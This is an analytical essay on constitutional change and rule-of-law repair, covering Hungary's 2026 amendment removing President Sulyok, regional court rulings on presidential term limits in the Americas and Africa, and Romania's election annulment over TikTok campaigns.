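In Verfassungsblog's *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (2026), the constitutional lawyer Nóra Chronowski defends the removal of President Sulyok on the basis of his record. In 2025 he signed the Fifteenth Amendment without comment, although it restricted LGBT rights and let ministers suspend the citizenship of some dual nationals. In her account, he began to invoke constitutional limits only when his own job was at stake. Sulyok could not have had the amendment struck down for its content, so the complaint is fair only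 in that he could have objected in public and did not.

Chronowski accepts that the clause had a clear target but argues that it was not truly tailor-made legislation, partly because Sulyok could still run for president again. That reason is unconvincing, because Tisza had the votes to choose the next president. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee calls the clause tailor-made but considers it acceptable as an exception if no milder means would work.

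### The critics' case

Human Rights Watch, which had criticised Orbán's government for years, warned on 25 June that the rushed amendment could halt progress towards restoring the rule of law. It objected that the plans to remove the president and the head of the Constitutional Court lacked due-process safeguards. Neither man would have a hearing to answer specific accusations.

Fidesz's Gergely Gulyás accused the new majority of "misusing the authority it was granted", as Spike reports in *Hungarian Prime Minister Magyar to amend constitution to remove President Sulyok*. The plan does resemble Fidesz's own methods, which is also why the complaint invites ridicule. The Fundamental Law still contains clauses from the Orbán years that ended the terms of the Supreme Court president and the data protection commissioner. The underlying objection, which Sulyok's office made in a statement quoted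 in The European Conservative's *Hungarian President Turns to Constitutional Court Over Attempts To Remove Him*, is that amendments should create general rules and not settle individual cases.

The official reasons for the removal were also thin. The draft's explanatory memorandum mentioned a serious loss of public trust in Sulyok but listed nothing he had done. The final version referred vaguely to an extraordinary mandate from the voters, according to Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026) in *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*. The three, all lawyers at the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, believe his removal could be justified, which makes their criticism more telling. They also dispute that the removals are transitional, since a later constitution will not reinstate the officials.

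An election mandate is a poor reason for removing an official because every party with a supermajority has one. Fidesz could have cited its 2010 victory to justify removing Baka. A justification based on specific acts and omissions would be harder for a later government to reuse against an official who had done the job properly.

### The Helsinki Committee's criteria

The Hungarian Helsinki Committee accepts that an official's security of tenure is a means of protecting the rule of law and can give way when it prevents its restoration. Before that happens, the government must show that the institution helped to erode the rule of law and that its head has irreparably lost public confidence. The Committee then applies these conditions, which it draws largely from the Venice Commission's March 2026 opinion on Poland's judges:

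1. The government gives clear and public reasons for the removal.
2. Experts and the public have a real opportunity to debate it first.
3. The removal does not cause disproportionate harm to the person who loses the office.
4. An independent procedure selects the successor.

A one-off law aimed at an individual must also be the least restrictive means available.

Sulyok's removal did not meet the first two conditions. It did not meet the fourth either, because parliament chose his successor under the old rules and Tisza needed no other party's support. Baka's reputation for independence makes this failing less serious, but only because Tisza happened to choose him.

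The Venice Commission's work on Poland suggests that it may want more individual assessment than Hungary provided. In June it advised against a presidential bill that would have protected about 3,000 contested judges, roughly 30 percent of the judiciary, from scrutiny. Itziar Gómez Fernández, the Commission's Spanish member, writes in a personal capacity in CEPC's *Restaurar el Estado de derecho y preservar el pluralismo* that a defective appointment does not always prove a lack of independence. She argues for an assessment with safeguards rather than automatic removal or blanket approval. That standard concerns thousands of ordinary judges, so it applies only partly to a president, though it applies better to four constitutional judges.

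### A test applied clause by clause

The Helsinki criteria cover removals, but amendments can also create offices or restrict who may stand for election. These four questions cover both:

- **Generality.** Does the rule bind the majority's own people as well as its opponents, and from the same date?
- **Due process.** Can the people it harms learn the reasons, answer them and obtain an independent decision?
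- **Consultation.** Did opponents and experts have enough time to change the text?
- **Concentration.** Can the majority do more without anyone else's consent than it could before?

The last question matters most for telling repair from capture, because repair should leave the majority facing stronger checks. The others help show whether a later government could copy the method for worse purposes. Generality is the easiest to fake, since the lower retirement age Fidesz introduced in 2012 applied to all judges but still let the government replace court leaders.

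Consultation was poor for every clause. Magyar had promised the prime minister's limit and the removal of senior officials before taking them to parliament, but the 12-year limit for members came without warning.

| Clause | General rule? | Due process? | Effect on the majority's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-year limit for prime ministers | Yes, but past service counts | No individual hearing | Limits Magyar, but excludes his main rival first |
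| End of Sulyok's presidency | No | None | Majority replaces an opponent's choice with its own |
| Retirement of constitutional judges at 70 | Yes, but it applied to sitting judges | None | Opens four seats on the court |
| Wider review by the Constitutional Court | Yes | Removes nobody | Reduces it |
| Twelve-year limit for members of parliament | Yes, but past service counts | No individual hearing | Weakens the opposition first |
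| Recall of the two court heads | Yes | Judges take part, details unsettled | Majority needs the judges' support |
| Fewer two-thirds laws | Yes | Removes nobody | Frees later governments, but weakens some safeguards |
| Asset-recovery office | Yes | Disputed | Gives the state new powers |

**The limit on prime ministers** is closer to repair than its timing suggests. It will also force Magyar out if he serves eight years, and Orbán had just governed for 16 consecutive years. But counting Orbán's past service takes a choice away from voters who want him back. A limit that counted only future years would have restrained every later prime minister without deciding who could lead the opposition in 2030.

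The case for the 12-year limit on members of parliament is the weakest. Many Fidesz members have sat continuously since 2018 and will reach the limit by the 2030 election, while Tisza members first elected in 2026 will not reach it until 2038. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee found no link between this rule and restoring the rule of law. It also doubts that the limit would pass the Strasbourg court's test, which it reads as requiring a serious threat to the democratic order and a proportionate response. By the test's standards, the limit looks like small-scale capture because it handicaps the opposition without repairing anything.

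The only argument for ending Sulyok's presidency is necessity, and the amendment itself weakened that argument. Under the old rules, the Fiscal Council could refuse its consent to a budget, and the president could dissolve a parliament that had not passed one by the end of March. Together, they could have forced an early election. Abolishing the council's veto was enough to remove that danger, so nobody had to be removed from office. Sulyok's power to refer laws to the Constitutional Court remained, but the government never explained why it had to end his term to deal with that.

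Some of the changes to the Constitutional Court look like repair and others like capture. Tisza restored powers that Fidesz had taken away in 2010 and let the judges choose their president, whereas Party A's first amendment removed powers from its court and packed it. Fidesz counts five departures rather than four (Ancsy 2026, *A Fidesz-frakció a Velencei Bizottság delegációjával találkozott Budapesten*), but neither number would give Tisza's appointees a majority of the 15 seats. Hungary had also used the retirement age of 70 before, and it is common in Europe. On balance the changes are repair, although Tisza could have let the four sitting judges finish their terms.

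The Hungarian Helsinki Committee wanted to go further by removing every constitutional judge whom Fidesz had chosen without meaningful opposition involvement. That criterion is more consistent than age, because it concerns the flaw in the appointments. But it would also open more seats, and Tisza could fill them alone under the present rules, repeating the original problem on a larger scale. The Committee therefore made its proposal conditional on new rules that give the opposition a real part in choosing judges.

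**The recall of court heads** does better on this test than the Committee's verdict suggests. Judges could start proceedings, and according to Magyar, parliament could act only if two thirds of the judges agreed. The Committee calls for removing the recall from the text because judges might fear retaliation, and because a court president who lost the support of most judges could survive with just over a third. It would prefer parliament to replace Varga directly, since Fidesz had changed the law to make him eligible and ignored the objection of the judges' council. The Committee's objections are good reasons to doubt the recall will work. But a secret ballot would reduce the fear of retaliation, and a rule that requires the judges' consent is harder for a future Fidesz government to abuse than a precedent for direct removal.

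Reducing the number of laws that require a two-thirds majority addresses the Venice Commission's main complaint of 2011. A later government will be able to change tax and pension policy with an ordinary majority, and Tisza will find it harder to lock in its own choices. But the draft went too far by also removing the two-thirds requirement for the laws on the central bank, the State Audit Office and the data protection authority, because that requirement can protect such bodies from the next government.

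The clause creating the asset-recovery office is the hardest to judge this early. Recovering stolen public property is an ordinary part of repair. Fidesz objects that the office has very wide powers and that people have limited remedies against some of its measures. The party has an obvious interest in weakening an investigation into its years in office, but it is right that people need effective remedies. In February 2026 Advocate General Juliane Kokott advised the Court of Justice that the investigative powers of Orbán's Sovereignty Protection Office broke EU law, partly because the mere threat of an investigation could silence critics. Anyone who accepted that argument should also expect courts to have full control over the asset-recovery office under Magyar.

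The amendment also left much of the old constitution in place, including the definition of the family, the clause on homelessness and the Fifteenth Amendment's restrictions on LGBT people. Tisza could have repealed these provisions without cutting short anyone's tenure, so the need for speed cannot explain why it removed officials in July and left these provisions for later.

### How the EU judged Magyar

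In 2012 the Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had forced older judges out too abruptly. That case offers a way to compare the EU's treatment of the Fidesz and Tisza governments. Tisza gave four constitutional judges about seven weeks between the vote and the end of their terms, which is uncomfortably close to what the Court ruled against. But removing four judges at 70 does less damage than removing some 270 at 62, and Tisza was restoring a limit that Fidesz had removed for its own judges.

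The other precedent concerns the data protection commissioner whose term Fidesz ended when the Fundamental Law took effect. In 2014 the Court of Justice ruled that this broke EU law, even though Hungary had reorganised the whole office. It reasoned that the threat of early dismissal could lead an official into "a form of prior compliance with the political authority". Sulyok argues that this reasoning protects presidents too. The concern about incentives does apply to them, but the legal argument is much weaker, because EU rules expressly require independent data protection authorities and contain no similar rule for heads of state.

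The Commission therefore had legal reasons to treat Sulyok's removal differently. Its political response is harder to defend. On 29 May, the day Sulyok wrote to the Venice Commission, Ursula von der Leyen and Magyar announced their deal on frozen funds. It covered corruption, investment, the conditions for cohesion money, and fundamental rights such as academic freedom. It did not address how Tisza should use its supermajority, although Magyar had been demanding Sulyok's departure since April.

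Four days after parliament adopted the Seventeenth Amendment, the Commission's annual rule-of-law report credited Hungary with "intense reform efforts". Wahl cites the low number of prosecutions for high-level corruption as an example of the Commission's remaining concerns. The Commission may have finished most of the report before the vote, so the report is weak evidence that it approved of the amendment. Logos Press' *Hungary returns to EU rule of law controversy over constitutional reform* reports an allegation that the European Parliament's group leaders refused to schedule a debate on the amendment, but this needs better confirmation before it can count as strong evidence.

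The Commission was gentler with Magyar than it had been with Orbán in 2013, when Viviane Reding named three possible breaches of EU law within about a month of the Fourth Amendment. But Reding spoke after two years of criticism from the Venice Commission, and the EU had done little while Fidesz was writing the Fundamental Law in 2011. Orbán and Magyar both led EPP parties at the time. The EU was lenient with both men in their first months with a supermajority, although Magyar had a much better claim to the benefit of the doubt.

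The Commission could not have suspended money under the conditionality regulation over Sulyok's removal alone, because the removal posed no direct risk to the EU budget. But the Commission could have publicly asked Magyar to state his reasons and wait for the Venice Commission's urgent opinion. In July 2026 the EU had not yet restored any of the 16.4 billion euros in the deal, so the Hungarian government had a strong financial reason to listen.

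## Presidential term limits before the Inter-American and African courts

Hungary's new majority began its constitutional changes in 2026 by adding a term limit, whereas presidents with commanding majorities in Latin America and Africa have often removed them. Two regional human rights courts have confronted such changes more directly than any European court has. In 2020 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights ordered Benin to repeal a constitutional revision, but Benin kept it. In 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights declared in an opinion that indefinite presidential re-election is incompatible with the region's treaties, but El Salvador abolished its term limits four years later.

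### How cases reach the two courts

The Inter-American Court, in San José, Costa Rica, applies the *American Convention on Human Rights*, a treaty of the Organization of American States (OAS), whose members include nearly every country in the Americas. States that join the convention promise to change their own laws where necessary to give effect to its rights. Individuals cannot sue in the court themselves, but they can complain to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights in Washington, which can send a case to the court if the state has accepted the court's jurisdiction. OAS members can also ask the court for an advisory opinion on what the region's human rights treaties mean.

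The African Court, in Arusha, Tanzania, can apply any human rights treaty that the state being sued has ratified. Individuals and campaign groups can sue there directly only if their government has made a separate declaration allowing it.

| Court | Who can bring a case | Easiest way for a state to escape |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-American Court | Inter-American Commission or another state | Leave the whole convention, with a year's notice |
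| African Court | African Commission, states and African intergovernmental bodies; individuals where the state allows it | Withdraw the permission for individuals, with a year's notice |
| Strasbourg court | Individuals or another state | Leave the whole convention, with six months' notice |

In 1999, President Alberto Fujimori's government tried to withdraw Peru from the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights while remaining in the convention. The court refused to accept this because a state can leave its jurisdiction only by denouncing the whole treaty. The African Court's founding protocol has no rule on withdrawal, so the court set a one-year notice period in a 2016 case against Rwanda. Each court can report a state that disobeys a judgment to an assembly of governments, but neither can fine it.

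### The 2021 advisory opinion

In October 2019, Colombia asked the Inter-American Court about presidential re-election. By then, the top courts of Nicaragua, Honduras and Bolivia had set aside the term limits in their countries' constitutions, ruling that the limits violated the human rights of candidates and voters. Bolivia's court did so in 2017, a year after voters narrowly refused President Evo Morales another term in a referendum. Cerqueira (2020), in *Is there a Human Right to Indefinitely Run for Reelection?*, objected that judges were using the American Convention to alter provisions that should be changed only through the procedures for constitutional reform.

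The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Advisory Opinion OC-28/21* (2021) rejected those courts' reasoning by five votes to two. The judges found no treaty in the Americas, Europe or Africa that mentions a right to unlimited re-election, and only four OAS members that allowed it. Because a term limit restricts the right to stand for office, they asked whether the restriction was justified. They accepted the aim of preventing one person from holding on to power and found no other measure that would work as well. They considered the burden small, since a limit keeps one person off the ballot and voters can still choose someone else from the same party.

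The court then went further and held that states with presidential systems must have such limits. It gave four main reasons:

- Long rule by one person favours a single political camp and harms the political rights of minorities.
- Opposition parties weaken when they have no clear prospect of winning power.
- A president who stays for several terms can replace judges and officials whose terms were meant to outlast a single presidency.
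- An incumbent's advantages in publicity and public resources grow with time in office.

The judges concluded that a majority may not remove presidential term limits for its own benefit. They saw "the gradual erosion of democratic safeguards", rather than sudden coups, as the main danger to the region's democracies.

Judge Patricio Pazmiño Freire dissented mainly over the court's powers. He argued that it had treated the Inter-American Democratic Charter, a political declaration of 2001, as a human rights treaty, and had rewritten Colombia's second question. He also thought the court should have considered more carefully whether the opinion would prejudge a pending case about Nicaragua's president.

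Judge Eugenio Raúl Zaffaroni dissented on the merits. He opposes indefinite re-election himself, but he argued that the treaties' drafters left the subject out on purpose and that judges may not extend a treaty by analogy when popular sovereignty is at stake. He distinguished repeated re-election from a presidency for life, which abolishes elections, because a president who keeps running can lose. He noted that the United States had no term limit in its constitution until 1951 and elected Franklin Roosevelt four times, while narrow elites in Argentina and Brazil once strictly obeyed bans on re-election and passed the presidency among themselves. In his view, forbidding a third term treats voters as incapable of judging a candidate after two.

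Zaffaroni is right that term limits neither guarantee democracy nor are always necessary for it. The majority also offered little evidence for its claim that the risks of indefinite re-election had generally come true in the region. With only four countries to examine, it is hard to tell whether abolishing the limits caused the damage or presidents abolished them because they already dominated the state. But his reliance on free elections is weakest where the president has captured the bodies that run them. Term limits are also easier for an outside court to apply. It can see at once whether a constitution limits a president's terms, but may need years to judge whether twenty changes to courts and electoral law add up to capture.

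Scholars disagree about the opinion too. The Argentine constitutional lawyer Santiago (2021) agrees with the court on the rights involved but thinks it exceeded its advisory role on one point.

### El Salvador abolishes its limits

El Salvador's 1983 constitution contained six provisions to prevent presidents from staying in office after their term. One stripped citizenship rights from anyone who promoted re-election, and another, Article 248, barred parliament from amending the rules on presidential alternation. *From Term Limits to No Limits* (Olmedo, 2025) traces how President Nayib Bukele's party, Nuevas Ideas, got around these provisions.

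On 1 May 2021, the first day of El Salvador's new parliament, 64 of its 84 members voted to remove all five judges of the Supreme Court's Constitutional Chamber. Parliament gave the judges no prior hearing and appointed successors the same day, without the selection procedure the constitution required. On 3 September the new judges ruled that President Bukele could seek immediate re-election. They reasoned that the ban on re-election applied to the previous president and not to the sitting one. Bukele won the election of February 2024 with nearly 85 percent of the valid votes. His party, Nuevas Ideas, took 54 of the 60 seats in parliament, which the party had reduced from 84 seats eight months earlier.

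The ruling still allowed only one further term, and amending the constitution was slow because one parliament had to approve a change and the next, after an election, had to ratify it. On 29 April 2024, two days before its term ended, the outgoing parliament voted to let a single parliament do both if three quarters of its members agreed. The new parliament ratified this on 29 January 2025, so Nuevas Ideas used the old procedure to abolish it. But the revised Article 248 kept the ban on amending the rules on presidential alternation.

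El Salvador's parliament amended the constitution on 31 July 2025, by 57 votes to 3, to allow indefinite re-election, lengthen the presidential term from five years to six and abolish the run-off, so a candidate can now win without a majority. It approved and ratified the changes in three hours and 47 minutes. Amendments normally have to appear in the official gazette before ratification, and El Salvador Now's *Nuevas Ideas relied on Diario Oficial certifications to ratify constitutional amendments* (2025) reports that the Nuevas Ideas leader in parliament produced certificates from the gazette that same night. International IDEA's *Legislative Assembly approves indefinite presidential re-election* (2025) explains that the amendments also cut President Bukele's current term to three years, which brought the next election forward to 2027.

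Unlike Party A's amendments, the Salvadoran changes were not lawful at every step. An independent Salvadoran court could have struck down the last of them under Article 248, but the 2021 removals had left the country without one.

Bukele argues in his defence that 90 percent of developed countries let their head of government run again indefinitely and nobody minds, according to AP's *El Salvador’s ruling party clears the way for Bukele’s 3rd term* (2026). Most of those countries have prime ministers, whom parliament can dismiss at any time, whereas the court's 2021 opinion concerns presidents, whom parliament usually cannot dismiss. This distinction answers Bukele but leaves a gap in the court's reasoning, because a prime minister whose party holds a disciplined supermajority is no easier to dismiss than a president, as Viktor Orbán's long rule showed.

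### What the region did about it

The Inter-American Court issued its advisory opinion four years before El Salvador's amendment, so the country knew the court's view in advance, whereas the Venice Commission's opinions on Hungary had usually arrived months too late. But an advisory opinion is not an order, and a case against El Salvador would first have to pass through the Inter-American Commission. In 2023 the court ruled that Honduras had violated the rights of constitutional judges whom its parliament had removed in 2012. That precedent closely fits the removals in El Salvador, but the ruling took eleven years.

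Within days of the July amendment, the Commission called it a serious setback for democracy and criticised the lack of debate and public consultation, according to El Salvador Now's *IACHR warns of possible impacts on the rule of law* (2025). In September it issued *Precautionary Measure No. 929-25* (2025), a resolution on the detention of Enrique Anaya, a constitutional lawyer and critic of the government. It also examined the 2021 removals in its annual report. The human rights group Cristosal hoped this would lead to a review of El Salvador's checks and balances, according to YSUCA's *IACHR analysis of justices’ removal sets precedent* (2025).

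OAS governments had stronger powers. Under the Democratic Charter, they can assess an "alteration" of a member's constitutional order and send diplomatic missions, and two thirds of them can suspend a member if its democratic order is interrupted. They have suspended only Honduras under the charter, after its 2009 coup. Human Rights Watch's *El Salvador's Democracy Is Dying* (2025) criticized their Permanent Council for not even discussing the situation in El Salvador.

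The United States had condemned the 2021 re-election ruling as unconstitutional, but in August 2025 its State Department defended the amendment, saying that a democratically elected parliament had made it and that Salvadorans should decide how to govern their country (LatinNews' *US backs El Salvador’s abolition of term limits* (2025)). In July 2026 Nuevas Ideas confirmed Bukele as its candidate for the election of February 2027.

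### Article 23(5) of the African democracy charter

The African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance, in force since 2012, lists five kinds of unconstitutional change of government. They include coups, a refusal to leave office after losing an election and, under Article 23(5), any amendment that is "an infringement on the principles of democratic change of government". The African Union can suspend a state for any of the five, so on paper a lawfully passed amendment that keeps a president in power can bring the same penalty as a coup.

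The African Union has often suspended states after coups, but it does not appear to have ever suspended one under Article 23(5). For example, Guinea adopted a new constitution in March 2020 that let President Alpha Condé start counting his terms again, and he won a third in October. The African Union did not suspend Guinea then, but it did within a week of soldiers overthrowing Condé in September 2021.

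The clause does not say which amendments infringe the principles. Other governments decide, and some are led by presidents who have extended their own time in office and fear becoming targets themselves. The same fear helped to stall Article 7 in the EU. Coups are also easier to punish than these amendments, because every incumbent has an interest in discouraging them.

### The order to repeal Benin's revision

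The African Court had more success with Article 10(2) of the same charter, because the court did not need governments to vote before applying it. The article requires constitutional amendments to rest on "national consensus", obtained by referendum if necessary.

Benin's parliament passed a constitutional revision at the end of October 2019. The Constitutional Court approved it on 6 November and the president promulgated it the next day, according to a ruling of the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights. All 83 members of parliament voted for it, but all belonged to two parties that supported President Patrice Talon, because new electoral rules had kept the opposition off the ballot that April. The revision kept the two-term limit for presidents. It created a vice-president, grouped elections together, abolished the death penalty and reserved more seats for women (Zounmenou 2020). A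 new electoral code then required presidential candidates to have the backing of at least 16 members of parliament or mayors.

An anonymous citizen, XYZ, challenged the revision. On 27 November 2020 the African Court held that even a unanimous vote in a parliament without an opposition was not national consensus. It ordered Benin to repeal the revision and all later laws based on it, including the electoral code, before holding any election. It also ordered Benin to secure the independence of its Constitutional Court and awarded XYZ a token sum of one CFA franc (AfricanLII (2020)).

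A week later the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights decided two more cases on the revision. One of them, *Houngue Eric Noudehouenou v. Republic of Benin*, concerned the constitution and the electoral code together. *A new venue for the protection of political rights?* (2021) describes that case as being about the cumulative effect of the changes.

Repealing everything was a blunt remedy because it would also have removed the ban on the death penalty. The court could defend it by arguing that the fault was in how Benin had adopted the whole text.

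Zounmenou correctly predicted that the government would not obey. Talon won a second term in April 2021 with 86 percent of the vote under the rules the court had condemned. Another judgment of the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights records a later applicant's claim that Benin had failed to carry out a series of judgments, including those on the revision. In November 2025 parliament revised the constitution again, lengthening the presidential term from five years to seven and adding a senate. Benin's Constitutional Court rejected the opposition's challenges a month later (Benin Web TV (2025)).

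Citizens of Benin could not challenge the 2025 constitutional revision before the African Court in Arusha because Benin had withdrawn individuals' access to it. According to *Hossou v. Benin (Judgment on Jurisdiction)* (2022), Benin gave notice of the withdrawal on 24 March 2020, citing the court's interference in a commercial dispute and several rulings in favour of political opponents. The CIVICUS Monitor reports that in April 2020 Benin's Constitutional Court also ruled against the protocol that let citizens sue in the court of the West African bloc ECOWAS.

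### Stronger rulings and weaker penalties than in Europe

European courts have mostly dealt with the effects of constitutional change. In *Baka* the Strasbourg court ruled against the dismissal of one judge, and in April 2026 the Court of Justice ruled against a statute. The African Court, by contrast, ordered a state to repeal a constitutional revision, and the Inter-American Court ruled out a class of amendments in advance. Neither court relied on the state having broken its own amendment rules, a factor that had made the Polish cases easier to decide.

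The consensus rule is especially relevant to a party with a supermajority, because it requires broad agreement as well as enough votes. Hungary's Fundamental Law, passed without opposition votes, would probably have failed the African test, and Péter Magyar's rushed Seventeenth Amendment might have failed it too. PACE could only urge Fidesz to seek consensus, because European law does not require it.

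Under such a duty, if consensus means the opposition's consent, a party that has captured the state could lose an election and still block constitutional repairs. A referendum avoids that veto, although a government that controls the media may win one easily.

The African and American courts lack a penalty. Their regional organisations pay out nothing comparable to the EU's cohesion funds, and governments there have been unwilling to suspend a member over an amendment. Money was available in El Salvador's case, however, because the International Monetary Fund had agreed a 1.4-billion-dollar programme with Bukele's government in February 2025. The programme was worth about 4 percent of the country's GDP, while the EU was blocking funds worth about 7 percent of Hungary's GDP in 2026. But the IMF lends for economic purposes and has no mandate to enforce the Inter-American Court's opinions, whereas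 the EU's courts, budget and conditions belong to one organisation.

### Exit and later reform

Benin gave notice that it would withdraw individuals' access to the African Court eight months before the court ruled on its constitution, so that ruling did not prompt the withdrawal. The withdrawal took effect a year after notice, in March 2021, which gave the court time to issue all three judgments on the constitutional revision. Rwanda, Tanzania, Côte d'Ivoire and Tunisia have also withdrawn access since 2016. Rwanda acted while an imprisoned opposition leader was suing it, and Côte d'Ivoire a week after the court had ruled in favour of an exiled rival of the president. Governments seem to withdraw when a court intervenes over a particular opponent or prosecution, whereas they can ignore a ruling on the constitution.

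A court that tried to keep governments from leaving by being cautious would have to avoid the cases of persecuted politicians, which are among the most important it hears. Making withdrawal harder is a better protection. A government can close the African Court to its citizens and keep every other benefit of membership, but to leave the Inter-American Court, it has to publicly renounce a whole human rights treaty. This requirement does not stop every government, as Venezuela renounced the treaty in 2012.

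Nicaragua ignored the court without leaving the convention. In a judgment notified in January 2025, the court held that President Daniel Ortega's re-election in 2011 had violated the rights of his opponent Fabio Gadea. It ordered Nicaragua to bring its law into line with the 2021 advisory opinion, making that opinion binding on the state (*Nicaragua Is Responsible for the Violation of the Political Rights* (2025)). A week later Nicaragua's parliament gave final approval to a reform that lengthened the presidential term and made Ortega's wife co-president. A lawyer quoted by Confidencial expects the judgment to help candidates elsewhere who lose unfair elections. Such cases may take a long time, since Gadea waited more than 13 years.

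Peru offers some support for the claim that rulings help later reformers. In 1997 Fujimori's majority removed three constitutional judges who had opposed his plan to run for a third term, and the judges took their case to the Inter-American system. When his government collapsed in November 2000, Peru's parliament reinstated them, and two months later the new government cancelled Peru's attempted withdrawal from the court's jurisdiction. A bribery scandal, not the court, brought Fujimori down. But the pending case had kept the judges' claim open, and because the court had rejected the withdrawal, the new government could return without having to rejoin.

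The clearest use of the 2021 opinion was in Bolivia, where the Constitutional Court relied on it in December 2023 to reverse the 2017 ruling and hold that nobody has a right to indefinite re-election. This kept Morales out of the 2025 presidential race. The judges had just extended their own expired terms, and the decision suited President Luis Arce, who had become Morales's rival. The opinion took effect in Bolivia because, unlike in El Salvador, people in power wanted to use it.

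## Romania's annulled election and Hungary's 2026 campaign: judging digital manipulation from outside

The judges in San José and Arusha could read the constitutional changes they ruled on. An outside body that suspects digital manipulation of an election has much less evidence to examine, because the ballots are genuine and the dispute is about what led people to cast them. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election on grounds of digital manipulation in December 2024. In Hungary, the governing party filled the 2026 campaign with AI-generated videos and lost the election.

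### Romania cancels a vote

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 23 percent of the vote. Most polls had put him below 10 percent, and he had declared no campaign spending. Two other candidates asked the Constitutional Court to annul the round, alleging breaches of campaign finance rules and deception of voters. The court ordered a recount, confirmed the result on 2 December and allowed the runoff to go ahead on 8 December.

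On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence reports about the campaign. Two days later the court reversed itself on its own initiative and cancelled the whole election. The decision was unanimous, according to Albert (2024) in *TikTok and the Romanian elections*. The court found that hidden use of digital technologies and AI, and undeclared money, had manipulated voters and distorted the competition between candidates.

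The intelligence reports described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active in support of Georgescu two weeks before the vote. The authorities accused him of benefiting from illegal promotion on TikTok, and The Brussels Times names the TikTok user Bogdan Peșchir as a distributor in that campaign. Officials said Peșchir paid about 381,000 dollars in a month to people who promoted Georgescu.

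This is good evidence that somebody ran a coordinated and partly undeclared campaign, but weaker evidence of who was behind it. Gabriel Elefteriu of the Council on Geostrategy, a think tank, told Brussels Signal (2025) that the documents contained no concrete evidence of Russian interference. The Romanian news site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, then in government, had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that ended up helping Georgescu.

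The evidence covered accounts and payments, but nobody established whether the TikTok campaign won Georgescu enough votes to put him in the runoff. He finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-placed candidate, so he would have missed the runoff if one in six of his 2.1 million voters had stayed at home. But fewer than 3,000 votes separated second place from third, so even a very weak campaign could have changed who faced him.

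A surprising result is poor evidence of manipulation. *Synthetic Influence* (Demény, Krekó and colleagues, 2026) treats the gap between the polls and the result in Slovakia's 2023 election as evidence that a fake audio recording had an effect. The Smer party led by about one point in the last polls and won by five, but final polls often miss by that much without any fake recording. The paper also describes a fake video in which the Irish presidential candidate Catherine Connolly withdrew three days before the 2025 vote. She had 40 percent in her last poll and won with 63, so the same method would suggest, absurdly, that the fake helped her.

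Romania's repeat election in May 2025 suggests that much of Georgescu's support was real. The authorities had barred him from standing, but George Simion, a nationalist who presented himself as Georgescu's ally, won 41 percent in the first round, more than the 37 percent the two men had won between them in November 2024. Simion then lost the runoff to Nicușor Dan. Some voters may have backed Simion out of anger at the annulment, however.

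### What a court must show before it annuls an election

On 13 December 2024, PACE's president asked the Venice Commission for an urgent report, which it published six weeks later. The *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) sets out general standards and leaves open whether the Romanian court was right.

Under the Venice Commission's electoral code, a court should be able to annul an election if irregularities may have affected the outcome. Critics of annulment often assume that the court must prove manipulation changed the result, but the Commission calls this "too high a hurdle". The court must first establish the irregularities by clear facts, then find them serious enough to raise genuine and objective doubts about the result. National rules on the second step differ.

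| Country | What judges must find about the effect on the result |
|---|---|
| Norway, Romania | More likely than not |
| Germany | A concrete and not entirely remote possibility |
| Estonia, Serbia, South Korea | A possible effect, which must also be substantial or significant |
| Austria | A breach of a rule meant to prevent manipulation, if it could have influenced the result |

Austria's court applied its rule in 2016 to annul a presidential runoff over the handling of postal votes, although there was no evidence of fraud. Alexander Van der Bellen, who had won the annulled vote, also won the rerun.

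Judges can often estimate the effect of double voting or lost ballots by counting them. Because they cannot measure a campaign's effect this way, the Venice Commission asks them to explain their method and evidence with particular care. What candidates say is mostly protected speech, even if opponents call it disinformation, and the commission finds it hard to see how it could justify an annulment. Hidden funding and undisclosed sponsors can justify one if the breach was large enough. Foreign interference can also be a ground for annulment.

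But popularity online is not a breach, so judges have to decide whether support from strangers on social media was part of the candidate's campaign. They are not allowed to base that decision on classified intelligence alone.

Romania Insider's *Venice Commission concludes Romania's annulment of presidential elections was problematic* argues that the Romanian ruling breached most of these principles, and the Romanian rights group APADOR-CH also found several violations. The criticism is strongest on procedure. The commission says courts should annul elections on their own initiative only in exceptional cases that the law clearly regulates, and should hear the affected candidates first. Romania's electoral law has an article on cancelling a presidential election at a candidate's request, but the judges relied on a general clause in the constitution. The judges could answer the objection about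 secrecy by pointing to the declassified reports, but these are intelligence summaries, and readers still cannot check the data behind them.

### Strasbourg declines and Brussels investigates TikTok

Georgescu unsuccessfully asked the European Court of Human Rights on 16 December 2024 to stop the annulment. On 6 March 2025 three judges unanimously declared his application inadmissible, and their decision is final. *Inadmissiblity decision concerning Romania* (2025) explains that the convention's right to free elections covers only the "legislature", and that Romania's president lacks the powers to count as part of it. The court added in a question-and-answer notice that it had not judged the fairness of the election or the annulment.

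That gap would not protect a party seeking a supermajority, because it has to win seats in a parliament. In parliamentary cases, the Strasbourg court asks whether irregularities genuinely prejudiced the outcome. In a Bulgarian case, it also held that annulling votes over minor or formal faults can itself violate the right to free elections. The court can therefore correct a national court that annuls too readily or one that ignores serious abuse, but only after the domestic courts have finished.

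The European Commission investigated TikTok, not the vote itself. It ordered TikTok to preserve data linked to the election and opened formal proceedings on 17 December 2024, according to Reuters. The case rests on the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, including risks to elections. The proceedings cover TikTok's recommendation system and its handling of political advertising, according to SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (2024).

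The European Commission has to show only that TikTok managed the risk badly, not that anyone changed their vote. This makes the case easier to prove, but while it can end in a fine for TikTok, it cannot change who holds office. The Commission does not appear to have reached a decision by early December 2026. Its preliminary findings against TikTok in July 2026 concerned minors' accounts, as IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026) reports.

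### AI videos in Hungary's campaign

Fidesz and its allies used AI-generated video more than anyone else in Hungary's 2026 campaign. Demény and colleagues know of no other EU country where a government has spread deepfakes on this scale. The most active publisher was the National Resistance Movement (NEM), one of whose founders was on Fidesz's candidate list. The opposition used AI video much less, and most of it came from a news site linked to the small Democratic Coalition party.

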